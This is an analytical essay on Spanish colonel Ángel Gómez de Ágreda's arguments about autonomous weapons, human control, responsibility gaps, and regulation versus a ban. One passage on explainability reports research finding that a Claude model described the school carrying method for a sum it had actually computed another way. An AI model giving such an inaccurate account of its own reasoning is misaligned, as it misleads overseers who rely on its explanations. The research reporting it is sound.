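# Ángel Gómez de Ágreda on artificial intelligence in war and autonomous weapons

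## Who Gómez de Ágreda is and what the debate on military AI is about

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda is a colonel of the Spanish Air and Space Force, now in the reserve, who writes about geopolitics, cybersecurity and the military use of artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2019 he has published on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and on the software that informs commanders' decisions. In February 2020 he told an interviewer that it did not seem ethical to leave the decision to kill to a computer program. He also said that banning such weapons was the wrong debate to have and that regulating their use was the realistic one. Many people who share his ethical objection disagree with him about a ban.

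### Career

Ángel Gómez de Ágreda writes about AI as a military officer and analyst who has seen armed forces buy and use technology. According to Ariel, the publisher of his book *Mundo Orwell* (2025), he trained as a military transport pilot and parachutist, and later served as head of cooperation at Spain's joint cyber defence command, chief geopolitics analyst at the Ministry of Defence, and defence attaché in South Korea and Japan. He has a doctorate in organisational engineering from the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and master's degrees in terrorism and in European security and defence policy.

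As attaché, Gómez de Ágreda probably covered Japan from Seoul. Ayllón (2024), in *España abrirá por primera vez una agregaduría de defensa en Japón*, reported in October 2024 that Spain was about to open its first defence attaché's office in Tokyo.

He drew on the posting in a chapter of *La inteligencia artificial en la geopolítica y los conflictos* (2024), published by the defence ministry's Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos, and says he chose these two countries because of his "direct experience". The chapter is mostly about a shortage of people. South Korea conscripts all its men for up to two years but still has fewer than half the troops that North Korea can mobilise, and its birth rate keeps falling. Its capital is less than 30 kilometres from the border. So South Korean planners have turned to machines. Hyundai Rotem and Rainbow Robotics are building an armed four-legged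 robot for counter-terrorist operations, and an experimental army brigade called Army Tiger is to combine soldiers in armoured vehicles with armed drones and robots by 2027.

Japan has an even older population and has moved in the same direction. Its five-year budget for uncrewed vehicles rose tenfold, to one trillion yen for 2023–27. Gómez de Ágreda notes that the Japanese government of the time worried about relying too heavily on the judgement of machines, but he saw no such worry in Seoul.

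A government short of recruits can use autonomous weapons in place of soldiers it does not have. A ban would therefore hurt South Korea more than it would hurt a country with a large army or a quiet border, which is part of the background to Gómez de Ágreda's doubts about banning these weapons. In the chapter, he still insists that people must keep control of their actions and responsibility for them, whether they act alone or within a chain of command.

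### Main texts

The earliest of his main texts on the subject is *Usos militares de la inteligencia artificial, la automatización y la robótica*, a working paper he wrote with six co-authors. The Centro Superior de Estudios de la Defensa Nacional, the ministry's centre for advanced defence studies, published it in November 2019. The title distinguishes three things that people treat as one in everyday speech. Automation means a machine carries out a fixed procedure, robotics gives a machine a body that can move and handle objects, and AI lets a machine classify, predict or choose in cases nobody specified beforehand. A military system may have any one of these without the others. One co-author, Inmaculada Mohíno Herranz, wrote a chapter on sensors that record soldiers' vital signs, with examples of exoskeletons, the powered frames that help a soldier carry weight. Gómez de Ágreda has since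 described sensors of this kind as the basis of nearly every military use of AI, because they supply the data.

*Mundo Orwell*, first published in 2019 and subtitled "survival manual for a hyperconnected world", is for general readers and ranges more widely, covering manipulated information, lost privacy, the changing nature of work and the threat to civil liberties. It approaches war through persuasion. Gómez de Ágreda defined war as a confrontation of wills in an interview about the book on 6 February 2020 with Fundación Pablo VI, a Catholic foundation on whose digital ethics seminar he served as an expert. He reasoned that anyone who alters our will may therefore be committing an act of war without firing a shot.

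Later in 2020, Gómez de Ágreda published "Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems" in *Telecommunications Policy*. In it, he proposes that ethical principles developed for weapons can be applied to AI in general. In 2021 he co-wrote two articles, one on deepfakes and one on the ethics of a world that is part physical and part digital. *Taxonomía de la inteligencia artificial en el entorno cognitivo de los conflictos* (2023), which he wrote with Flores Vivar and Gómez-López, classifies hostile uses of AI by their purpose rather than by the technology behind them.

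He published three relevant texts in 2024. His January survey for the law faculty of the University of Navarra covers the technology of current wars, from cheap drones and hypersonic missiles to digital copies of aircraft for training and maintenance. The chapter on Korea and Japan appeared in June. The third text, "Más que robots asesinos" ("More than killer robots"), appeared in the journal *Escenarios Actuales* and deals with AI that shapes military decisions.

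Since then his work has moved further from weapons. Gómez de Ágreda's *Un mundo falaz* (2026), published in February, is about how technology, disinformation and geopolitics shape people's picture of reality without their noticing. That September, he told El Plural in *Ángel Gómez de Ágreda* (2026) that three big technology companies have absolute control over reality and more power than states. His most direct statements on autonomous weapons are several years older, from before the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East put far more of this technology into use.

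### Weapons, loops and advice

Much of the disagreement about autonomous weapons is over which weapons count as autonomous. An anti-personnel mine is an automatic weapon because it has one fixed response to one stimulus, exploding when someone steps on it. The drone the United States used to kill the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020 was remotely piloted, so a distant crew flew it and decided when to fire. The usual example of an autonomous weapon is a missile-defence battery set to act on its own. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer selects which of several threats to engage, and it launches an interceptor without waiting for an order.

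Gómez de Ágreda himself used the missile-defence example when he spoke to Fundación Pablo VI. He said that more than 130 autonomous weapon systems were already in operation and that they were nothing like the Terminator. The total would be much smaller under a stricter definition, because many air defences follow fixed rules about the speed and path of an approaching object and would count as automatic instead. He gave two practical reasons for doing without a remote pilot. An enemy can jam the radio link to a drone, whereas an autonomous weapon keeps working when the signal fails. A radio link also gives away a position, so a weapon that sends and receives nothing is harder to find.

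He also mentioned that some people compare autonomous weapons to landmines. A soldier lays a mine for a precise purpose, and years later it kills someone nobody meant to harm. An autonomous weapon likewise acts after the person responsible has stopped watching, though usually for hours rather than decades. He himself concluded that whoever programs a weapon for a mission should answer for the result, including consequences nobody foresaw.

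In its 2022 white paper, South Korea's defence ministry sets out three steps, from remotely operated systems to semi-autonomous ones and then to full autonomy. Gómez de Ágreda, who reports this in the volume from the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos, finds it significant that the ministry names the last step so openly.

A second set of terms describes the person's role. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. A human is *in the loop* when the weapon cannot fire until that person approves, as with the crew of a remotely piloted drone. A human is *on the loop* when the weapon acts by itself but that person watches and can stop it, as with an officer supervising a ship's missile defences. A human is *out of the loop* when nobody can intervene after launch. A loitering munition, for example, is a drone or missile that stays over an area until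 a target appears and then strikes it. Its operators would be out of the loop if they sent it beyond radio contact, set to choose its own target.

The same equipment can fit more than one of these descriptions. The crew of an air-defence battery may approve each shot on a quiet day and switch to automatic mode when twenty missiles arrive together. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee much either, since an officer with four seconds to veto an interception has very little time to think. Lawyers and diplomats therefore speak of *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people understand and direct a use of force well enough to answer for it. The phrase had reached Spanish defence circles by 2019, when the Ministerio de Defensa's *La inteligencia artificial aplicada a la defensa* included a section on it and another on whether responsibility belongs to people or to machines.

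Armed forces want AI for more than weapons. *Uso militar de aplicaciones de inteligencia artificial* (2022), the text of a February 2020 talk by the Spanish army general Roldán Tudela, lists uses in combat, command and control, and logistics. In the last two, the usual product is decision-support software, which gathers, filters or ranks information, or recommends actions, for a person who decides.

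The border between the two Koreas, for example, is 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide, and full of wild animals that set off false alarms. The South Korean company S-1 is developing a system that collects ordinary images, infrared images and sound, and uses AI to tell an intruder from an animal. The system raises the alarm, and soldiers decide how to respond. Another South Korean firm has been working since 2018 on software that searches commercial satellite images for changes at North Korean launch sites that might mean a missile launch is imminent.

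The demand for such tools comes from the quantity of data. Pérez Martínez (2026), in *Agentes inteligentes y escribas de Inteligencia Artificial*, observes that sensors, command systems, cyberspace and open sources now produce more data than people can process. Somebody or something has to select what a commander sees, so the line between advice and action is less firm than the definitions suggest. If a soldier fires at whatever the system marks as an intruder, the software has in effect chosen the target, even though a human remains in the loop and the weapon is an ordinary rifle. Drones make the problem worse by shortening the time between the alert and the shot. López Díaz (2026), in *La Inteligencia Artificial, los drones y los sistemas autónomos*, a newspaper column from November, writes that combining drones with AI speeds up the attack and blurs human control.

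### Geneva and the three positions

States discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose separate protocols restrict particular arms, such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members first took up autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and a group of government experts has worked on the issue since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a result. In 2020 Gómez de Ágreda complained that the group was still stuck on definitions and was avoiding any decision to limit the weapons. By June 2024 he was recommending that states look for other routes to a common code of conduct.

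The debate has three main positions: ban autonomous weapons, limit their use, or welcome them for their precision. Gómez de Ágreda argues for limits. In Spain, campaigners for a ban include Rodriguez Alvarez, a law lecturer who belongs to the Stop Killer Robots campaign and has been a delegate to the CCW. In *Ante el abismo de la inteligencia Artificial*, he counts machines that kill without meaningful human control among the greatest present threats to humanity. One argument for a ban is about accountability, because the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can each blame one of the others when a program selects the victim. An essay in Revista IDEES, *El lado oscuro de la inteligencia artificial*, raises the same concern about automated credit scoring, arguing that handing decisions to machines weakens the systems that hold people responsible.

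Others welcome autonomous weapons for their precision, an argument Gómez de Ágreda attributes to the main manufacturers. They reason that because a machine does not tire or panic, it will distinguish better between soldiers and civilians and kill fewer bystanders. Tests could in principle confirm or refute this prediction, which he remarked in 2020 assumes a very advanced level of AI. His main reply does not depend on the tests, though. He said that even a perfectly accurate weapon cancels a person's dignity, because a program with no feelings or empathy settles the outcome in advance.

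Anyone who accepts that reply has a reason to want a ban, since better engineering cannot remove the objection. Gómez de Ágreda accepts it but still favours permitting the weapons and limiting their use. He is not the only Spanish officer asking for rules. In *Conferencia inaugural*, Millán Martínez (2025), a lieutenant general at the defence ministry's information systems centre, called it urgent to set up ethical and legal frameworks for military AI that preserve human dignity. Limits could cover the kinds of target, the area and time in which a weapon may operate, or the supervision it requires. But none of these answers the point about dignity by itself, because a weapon confined to one valley for one hour may still kill a person whom no human chose. His preference for limits therefore rests on a judgement about what states will agree to and obey, and his moral argument has to be weighed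 separately.

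## His case for applying weapons ethics to all AI

In *Ethics of autonomous weapons systems and its applicability to any AI systems*, Gómez de Ágreda (2020) proposes that weapons ethics should govern AI in general. He attaches two conditions that are not easy to meet: people must understand how the algorithms work, and they must keep enough control over them.

### The argument from dual use

Most AI is a *dual-use technology*, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. His example is the exoskeleton, a powered frame that can help a disabled person walk again or make a soldier stronger and faster. Yet the people who write codes of ethics for AI largely ignore its military uses. A company that follows such a code has little guidance once an army buys its product.

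Gómez de Ágreda thinks a freeze on research is neither possible nor desirable. A freeze on exoskeletons, for instance, would keep them from disabled people as well as soldiers. He finds the status quo no better. He therefore compares civilian codes with military ones and concludes that most of the principles hold for any human use of AI, provided that people meet the two conditions. People who meet them keep their *human agency*, the capacity to form a judgement and act on it, and remain morally responsible whether the system is in a hospital or on a battlefield.

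Google faced the dual-use problem in Project Maven, a contract with the Pentagon. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt write that the plan was to use Google's large collection of video to train image-recognition software for military drones. Staff protested and Google withdrew. Its chief executive then published principles that excluded weapons but left room for other military work. Galliott and colleagues think it virtually impossible to tell in advance which AI applications someone could turn into weapons. They start from the same problem as Gómez de Ágreda but apply civilian principles to military AI, the reverse of his approach. His demands more of civilian developers, who would have to meet standards meant for weapons.

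Gómez de Ágreda explains how he chose the codes most clearly in his doctoral thesis on the same theme, *Ética del ecosistema híbrido cognitivo entre el espacio físico y el ciberespacio* (2021). He started from more than a hundred codes of AI ethics, extracted the principles they had in common, and then added a chapter on lethal autonomous weapons as the most extreme use of AI. With so many codes, he could hardly have picked only those that suited him. But the method measures agreement among the codes, and a principle may appear in all of them because it is vague enough for anyone to sign. He himself told Fundación Pablo VI in February 2020 that ethical codes often hide an unwillingness to pass laws and turn into propaganda.

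On the military side he relied on the Geneva talks. In an article with the engineer and economist Claudio Feijóo, part of Diecisiete's *Ética y revolución digital* (2021), he lists ten principles that the UN expert group drew up in 2018 and derives seven rules that the two men would apply beyond weapons:

- People stay responsible, however autonomous the machine is.
- People supervise every phase of development and use, as well as the final decision.
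- Each person in the chain answers for an unlawful use.
- Developers and users take precautions against misuse.
- They also prepare for failures and breaches of security.
- Nobody treats robots as if they were human.
- The rules hinder peaceful development as little as possible.

Rules for an extreme case do not automatically suit ordinary ones. Perhaps a person should approve every missile launch, but a spam filter would be useless if a person had to approve every deletion. To extend weapons ethics to all AI, Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo need a reason that does not depend on killing. Their reason, given in Diecisiete, is that dignity has nothing to do with lethality and depends on a person's ability to exercise independent judgement. If they are right, rules should be stricter the more of a decision a system takes away from someone. Software that decides who gets a loan or a hospital bed would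 then need close supervision, and a spam filter would need very little.

### Six principles in civilian and military use

Gómez de Ágreda found six principles that most codes share: beneficence, human dignity, privacy, human autonomy, fairness and explainability. In their summary of the 2020 article, Rutger Doting and Zeger Mouw describe how he applies them in both settings. Some principles mean much the same in each, while others keep their name but impose a different duty.

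Beneficence means that AI should improve people's well-being, as a more accurate diagnosis does in civilian life. In war, the benefit may be that a system predicts targets better than a person can. But Gómez de Ágreda warns that the system might show its operator only "go" or "no go", which could escalate a situation. An officer looking at an unclear image can wait, send a patrol or fire a warning shot. A screen with two options leaves out all of these, along with the system's reasons and any sign of how uncertain it is. An officer who feels threatened may see "no go" as doing nothing.

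Many codes pair beneficence with non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes non-maleficence, along with freedom and autonomy, as especially challenging in military use. Lamas López and Peralta Gutiérrez include it among their principles for military AI and write of avoiding *unintended* harm. That qualification makes the principle workable for weapons but changes it considerably, because it allows a weapon to harm its targets, while a medical device should harm nobody.

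Fairness changes in a similar way. In civilian life, it means that a system should not base decisions on biased data. For weapons, Gómez de Ágreda connects it with proportionality, the legal rule against causing civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These tests are separate, since software with unbiased data could still recommend bombing a full apartment block to kill one rifleman.

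The principle of privacy is easier to extend to other kinds of AI. He treats it as the basis of the other principles and wants people to obtain and process data carefully. Sensors that record a soldier's pulse collect the same kind of information as a hospital monitor, although a soldier may find it harder to refuse them. He bases his objection to letting a machine decide who dies on dignity, the value people have simply because they are human.

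According to Doting and Mouw, human autonomy matters most to him. The principle concerns how much of a decision remains with the person in civilian use and who pulls the trigger in military use. He adds that even when a human is in the loop, AI may sway that person's opinion. He regards it as a hostile act when AI systems coerce people, which fits his definition of war as a confrontation of wills. Since he also holds that machines cannot bear responsibility, responsibility for the hostile act must lie with whoever builds or uses the system.

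It is less clear where coercion begins. In Diecisiete, Gómez de Ágreda and Feijóo define autonomy as the capacity to think, decide and act without influence from others. Nobody has that much independence, because teachers, newspapers and satellite navigation apps influence people every day. Gómez de Ágreda would need a narrower test to call a system hostile, such as whether it deceives people or removes their options.

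Explainability, the principle that an AI system should be able to explain why it made a particular decision, applies equally in both settings. It is also the first of his two conditions.

### Who answers for an attack

Under his rule, whoever programs a weapon for a mission is responsible for the unforeseen results, but the rule does not specify who counts as the programmer. It could be the engineer who wrote the software years earlier or the officer who entered the target area that morning. The 2021 article extends this responsibility to everyone involved, from development to use.

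The philosopher Robert Sparrow had already argued, in *Killer Robots* (2007), that nobody in the chain can fairly take the blame when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity that would normally count as a war crime. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes the passage in which Sparrow gives his reasons. The more autonomous the weapon, the less its designers can properly answer for what it does. The officer who ordered its use would sometimes take full blame for actions he could not control. The machine itself cannot be held responsible because nobody can punish it. If someone must be able to answer for every war crime, then using such a weapon is wrong. Philosophers call this lack of anyone to hold responsible the *responsibility gap*.

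Gómez de Ágreda agrees with Sparrow about the machine but disagrees with him about the people. *AI and the future of IR*, an article on international relations, also supports Sparrow's view of the machine. It presents current AI as lacking the "reflexive autonomy" that a moral agent needs.

Holding engineers responsible is harder for him to justify. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that programmers cannot foresee every output of a system that learns, and that they work in teams whose members rarely understand the whole program. They may not know that their code is in a weapon, since an army could install software written for driverless cars in an infantry fighting vehicle. This last difficulty follows from Gómez de Ágreda's own premise that AI moves freely between civilian and military use. The more freely it moves, the less fair it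 is to blame its original developers for an attack. A more limited duty is easier to defend. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (2024) considers what developers of civilian AI should do differently in design, deployment and monitoring, given that someone may use their systems in a conflict. Engineers could reasonably be held responsible for neglecting those precautions without being blamed for every later use.

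The best reply to Sparrow is Schulzke's argument, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, that the military chain of command solves the problem because it already distributes responsibility. Commanders answer for their orders and supervision even though they do not control each shot their soldiers fire. Suppose an officer releases an autonomous weapon near a village for six hours and it attacks the village. She did not choose that target, but she exercised control when she decided to launch, by choosing the weapon, the place and the length of time.

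This reply works when somebody was careless. The harder case is when everyone took reasonable care and the weapon killed civilians anyway. Gómez de Ágreda would still hold people responsible, much as the law can make a company that uses explosives pay for damage it took every precaution to avoid. But courts do not normally convict people of serious crimes unless they were at fault. His rule could therefore justify compensation and an investigation, but not a war-crimes conviction.

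Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, separates these kinds of responsibility. He sees no gap in culpability, so someone may still deserve blame. He does see gaps in accountability (explaining what happened) and active responsibility (preventing harm beforehand). Gómez de Ágreda's conditions matter for these two because people cannot explain a system they do not understand or prevent harm from one they do not control.

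Martínez Morán, Aznar Fernández-Montesinos and Díez Ruiz (2026), in *Military Leadership and Command Ethics*, warn that individuals may feel less responsible for a decision when an organisation divides it among many functions. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, likewise insists that the moral burden stay with the humans who decide when and how to use force. An army could reduce the danger by recording before each mission who answers for the software, the target area and the launch. Without that kind of detail, no one could apply Gómez de Ágreda's formula, in which each member of the chain is responsible.

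### How much control and understanding are enough

The control condition is close to what diplomats call meaningful human control. In *Ética y control humano significativo en sistemas de armas autónomos letales*, Moliner González (2024) set out to define the phrase more precisely because writers so often treat it as a central legal and ethical requirement. In a later text, *Etica del uso de la IA en operaciones en el dominio cognitivo* (2026), the same Spanish military academy, the Academia de las Ciencias y las Artes Militares, calls for control that is effective and not merely nominal, including real supervision, an understanding of the context and the ability to abort.

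An operator who sees only "go" or "no go" would fail this test because she can abort but does not understand the context. An officer in charge of a ship's missile defences may do better, even if he approves no individual shot, because he knows that the only fast objects approaching over open sea are missiles, and he can switch the system off.

The possibility of aborting is a bigger problem for Gómez de Ágreda. He counts it as an advantage that a weapon can keep working without a radio link, but without that link nobody can call it back. Humans then have to exercise all their control before launch, by testing the weapon and limiting the area, time and type of target. That might be enough for an attack on warships far from any other traffic, but it rarely would be in a town, where civilians can enter the area after the weapon has left.

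Control is also a matter of degree. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) describes agency as distributed between people and machines, with some practices leaving more room for the human than others. Gómez de Ágreda's claim that his two conditions preserve human agency "fully" therefore seems too strong. A person who relies on software to find and rank targets has given up part of the judgement, even if she makes the final choice carefully.

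The condition about understanding is harder to meet with large neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numerical settings adjusted in training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Academia de las Ciencias y las Artes Militares' *IA frente al pensamiento critico y la moral* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that "we have no idea" how AI works. That is an exaggeration, since in March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced part of what happened inside one of its Claude models when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer instead described the school method of carrying the one.

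So a system's explanation of its own decision can be plausible but wrong, and the principle of explainability has to require more than a system that gives reasons. The tracing took hours of expert work for prompts of a few dozen words, so this kind of analysis is more likely to help an investigator after an attack than an operator during one. It also captured only a fraction of the computation, and because it was done on a language model, it may not carry over to software that recognises vehicles.

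A weaker kind of understanding is knowing how reliably a system performs and under what conditions. A pilot does not need to know the chemistry of a missile's fuel if she knows how often the missile misses and in what weather. Armed forces can learn this about a neural network by testing it. This is probably the only reading of Gómez de Ágreda's condition that today's large networks could satisfy, and the test results apply only while the conditions of use resemble the tests. An enemy has good reason to make them differ, by disguising vehicles or feeding the sensors false signals. If he means that people must understand the internal workings, his condition would rule out large networks for decisions about force, which is a much stricter policy than the regulated use he favours.

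### The comparison with driverless cars

If the same ethics applies to weapons and to other AI, objections to autonomous weapons may also count against civilian machines. Dombrovszki makes this argument about driverless cars. Hackers could take over either machine. Just as a weapon must distinguish soldiers from civilians, a car must interpret a police officer's hand signals and anticipate pedestrians who step out where they should not. When a driverless car kills someone, it is just as unclear whether to blame the manufacturer, the owner or nobody. Yet philosophers usually try to solve this problem for cars while treating it as grounds for banning autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki calls this an untenable double standard and concludes that people should accept both technologies or reject both, unless someone finds a morally relevant difference.

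In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser imagined a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not care about the harm he causes. They reasoned that anyone who objects to sending him into battle should also object to an autonomous weapon, because neither can act for moral reasons. They consider driverless cars different because the cars are meant to make traffic safer and rarely face lethal choices. Dombrovszki replies that political leaders and commanders must have the right intention, but a soldier following orders may not need it. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, from the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, also rejects both their argument and Sparrow's, and concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

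The comparison supports Gómez de Ágreda's view that civilian and military AI raise many of the same questions. It also means that he cannot use the responsibility gap as an argument against weapons alone, but he has little need to, because he thinks people can fill the gap. Dombrovszki, however, makes autonomous weapons and self-driving cars look more alike than they are. He expects the weapons to pose little danger to civilians because they will operate only in militarised zones, but armies often fight in cities. He also concedes that camouflage and deception are normal in battle, whereas other drivers seldom try to fool a self-driving car.

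The responsibility gap may be the same in theory for a self-driving car and an autonomous weapon, but it is much harder to close in war because attacks are harder to investigate. Police can usually examine the car, its data and the road after a fatal crash. The site of an air strike may be in enemy hands and the weapon destroyed, and the army that launched it has reasons to keep its records secret.

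## Why he favours limits on autonomous weapons over a ban

An army that can hide evidence of an unlawful attack can also hide a breach of a weapons treaty. In February 2020, Gómez de Ágreda explained why he expected a ban to fail, and his reasons can now be checked against later wars and negotiations.

### Precision and the laws of war

The case for autonomous weapons starts from how badly soldiers can behave. Font (2024), who opposes the weapons, sets it out in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*. Fear, anger and the wish for revenge lead people to kill unnecessarily, and some soldiers rape and torture. A machine does none of this unless someone programs it to. It also processes more information than a person. Perhaps the best argument is that it doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car coming too fast has to think of his own life. A machine could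 wait until the people in the car had shown their intentions, because its owner would lose only equipment.

Font replies that emotions also restrain people. In her example, the law may allow a soldier to shoot a child carrying a gun, but he may think of his own son and try to capture the child instead. This part of the argument is hard to settle because nobody has good figures for how often soldiers hold back out of pity or act out of rage.

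Font also doubts that the weapons could obey the laws of war. Attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians, and a Pashtun shepherd may carry the same Kalashnikov as a Taliban fighter. To tell them apart, an attacker needs some grasp of what each man intends. Proportionality is even harder to program, because people do not agree on how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify.

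These objections are much weaker at sea than in a village, so they support strict limits on where armed forces use autonomous weapons at least as well as they support a ban.

In *Ante el abismo del Armamento Autónomo*, Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, who both teach law in Barcelona and campaign for a ban, add an argument about accountability. It may be impossible to trace how an autonomous weapon reached a decision, in which case an investigator could not explain an attack. They also see no clear way to carry out the legal review that international law requires for new weapons. A weapon that learns could pass its review and then change. They fear, too, that once governments have paid to develop the technology, terrorists and private buyers will get hold of it.

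They want a binding treaty that forbids states from researching, developing or using weapons without meaningful human control. That is narrower than the word "ban" suggests. They would accept control set in advance, through legal and technical rules the system cannot override, as well as control by an operator during the attack. A weapon with firm limits on its targets might be allowed. Gómez de Ágreda wants similar limits, so he disagrees with them mainly about the ban on research and how much a treaty can achieve.

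### The argument from dignity

In a 2020 interview with Fundación Pablo VI, Gómez de Ágreda objected that even a precise autonomous weapon cancels its victim's dignity. This objection is difficult to apply consistently because ordinary warfare also kills people whom nobody has considered individually. An artillery crew firing at map coordinates, for example, may know nothing about the people there. A defender of the objection could answer that the crew chose that place at that moment and can stop if someone reports civilians nearby, while an autonomous weapon acts on a description that someone wrote earlier.

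The argument from dignity can also lead to more civilian deaths. If soldiers clearing a district would kill ten civilians by mistake and autonomous weapons would kill five, rejecting the weapons means accepting five more deaths so that a human makes the decisions. Gómez de Ágreda did not discuss such a case in the interview.

His objection is strongest against weapons that select people as targets. Homing in on a radar transmitter involves no judgement about a person, although it may kill the radar's crew. The International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar distinction in May 2021, when it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, ban unpredictable ones, and restrict the rest. These recommendations would fit Gómez de Ágreda's moral argument better than a complete ban or a general call for limits.

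### Why he expected a ban to fail

He favoured limits partly because autonomous weapons already exist. In 2020 he wrote that more than 130 systems were in operation, but he gave no source. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez cite a Future of Life Institute census of 256. That higher figure appears to date from 2016, so the gap probably reflects different definitions rather than growth in the number of systems. Font would count far fewer, because she reserves the word "autonomous" for weapons whose decisions come from neural networks.

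According to Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez, all 256 systems have human control at some stage, or can have it, so their treaty would let armies keep the systems under that control. Existing systems are an obstacle only to a ban on everything anyone calls autonomous, which these campaigners do not propose.

He gave the example of the crossbow, which he said the Second Lateran Council had already prohibited using the argument from dignity, "obviously, with no result". But the council's decree of 1139 covered only its use against Christians, and nobody inspected arsenals, so a ruler who dismissed his crossbowmen could not be sure that his neighbour would do the same. Modern treaties can do better. By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, and international inspectors had checked the work.

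Gómez de Ágreda also said history teaches that every weapon ever developed has ended up in use. This is too strong, because nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war, and in 1995 states banned blinding laser weapons before armies had adopted them widely. Even where he is right, a ban may still be worth having if it reduces the weapon's use. The Syrian government used sarin in 2013, but most armies have given up chemical weapons.

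Armies seldom give up a weapon that works well and has no good substitute. Gas was unreliable because the wind could turn and soldiers had masks; blinding lasers were a weapon armies could manage without. Autonomous weapons are harder to give up because they can keep working after the enemy has jammed their radio link.

### Loitering munitions and landmines

Loitering munitions have proved very useful. In January 2024, Gómez de Ágreda described how Azerbaijan's forces used drones such as the Israeli Harpy and Harop to attack the radars of Armenian air defences in the war over Nagorno-Karabakh, leaving the batteries almost completely blind. Air forces used to do this with very expensive combat aircraft, whose crews ran a high risk of being shot down. By the time he wrote, armies in Ukraine were using loitering munitions by the thousand.

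In 2020 he attributed the comparison between autonomous weapons and landmines to other people, but in 2024 he made it himself. He called loitering munitions potential versions of anti-personnel mines, limited in time but much less limited in space. A loitering munition has fuel for only a few hours but can search a wide area. Like a mine, it reacts to a stimulus with little or no human supervision. He added that after launch, the only role left for a human may be that of victim.

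In Font's account, by contrast, the operator of a loitering munition stays involved throughout, decides on the attack and can call it off. Both descriptions can be right, because the models differ. The Harpy detects radar signals and dives at their source by itself, while the Harop has a camera that lets an operator choose the target. Gómez de Ágreda also noted that these weapons attack with varying degrees of autonomy.

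The landmine comparison suits the Harpy better than the Harop, but even the Harpy differs from a mine in what sets it off. A child can set off an anti-personnel mine as easily as a soldier can, but few civilians operate the kind of radar that a Harpy targets. A drone that targeted human shapes would be much closer to a mine. Governments also turned against mines largely because mines kept killing farmers and children after wars had ended. A drone that runs out of fuel the same day leaves at most an unexploded warhead.

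In the same text, Gómez de Ágreda judged that states were very unlikely to regulate loitering munitions because the weapons had proved so valuable and effective. Four years earlier, he had called regulation the realistic alternative to a ban. He may have changed his mind after the wars in Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, or he may have meant in 2020 only that limits were more realistic than a ban. Either way, his reason for doubting a ban now counts against limits too. An army that refuses to give up a weapon because it wins battles will also resist a rule that makes the weapon less useful.

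### Why South Korea and Japan want autonomy

South Korea and Japan want uncrewed systems partly because they are short of recruits. In his June 2024 chapter for the Instituto Español de Estudios Estratégicos, Gómez de Ágreda adds that these systems reduce casualties, which he thinks are especially sensitive in ageing societies such as Japan.

Their neighbours add to the pressure. Five North Korean drones crossed the border near Seoul, and South Korea's response was questionable. Gómez de Ágreda warns that swarms of AI-guided drones could threaten the population as well as the army. North Korea has also displayed an underwater vehicle that it says can carry a nuclear charge to South Korean or Japanese ports with a high degree of autonomy. Japan is developing a fighter aircraft with Britain and Italy and wants drones to fly alongside it. In December 2023 it began research with the United States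 on the AI for such drones.

Some South Korean weapons are already close to the full autonomy that the defence ministry's 2022 white paper foresees. Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez Álvarez mention the Super aEgis II, a gun that can identify, track and destroy a distant target without an operator. Its manufacturer has said that a person will have to authorise live fire. If that safeguard is in the software, the army could remove it in a crisis and the gun would look the same. Inspectors can count mines or gas shells, but they cannot easily see whether a weapon is set to require a person's authorisation before it fires. This makes a ban hard to verify, and limits on use are at least as hard to verify.

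Japan was one of the first countries to join the US-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and South Korea has also endorsed it. Governments that endorse it promise to review the legality of their systems, test them and keep the ability to switch them off. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons. Gómez de Ágreda reports Japan's decision with approval. In 2020 he complained about ethical codes taking the place of laws, so his support in 2024 for a common code of conduct is a retreat from that position.

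Voluntary promises suit both governments because each can keep building what it had planned. When states discussed a binding agreement in Geneva in November 2026, two EU diplomats told Politico that South Korea and Japan were among those resisting it (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

### Landmines as a test

The main dispute is whether rules can bind states that would gain from breaking them. Landmines are a good test because governments have tried both limiting and banning them.

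In 1996, members of the CCW tightened its limits on landmines. The amended protocol requires armies to mark and fence certain minefields and fit some mines with a self-destruct mechanism. The United States, Russia, China and South Korea accepted it, but many other governments thought it too weak. Led by Canada, they left the CCW's consensus process and negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in Ottawa in 1997.

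More than 160 states joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China and both Koreas stayed out. Members still destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the legal trade almost disappeared. Even the United States used hardly any of them for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. A ban can therefore work fairly well without the strongest military powers, which one would not expect from Gómez de Ágreda's example of the crossbow.

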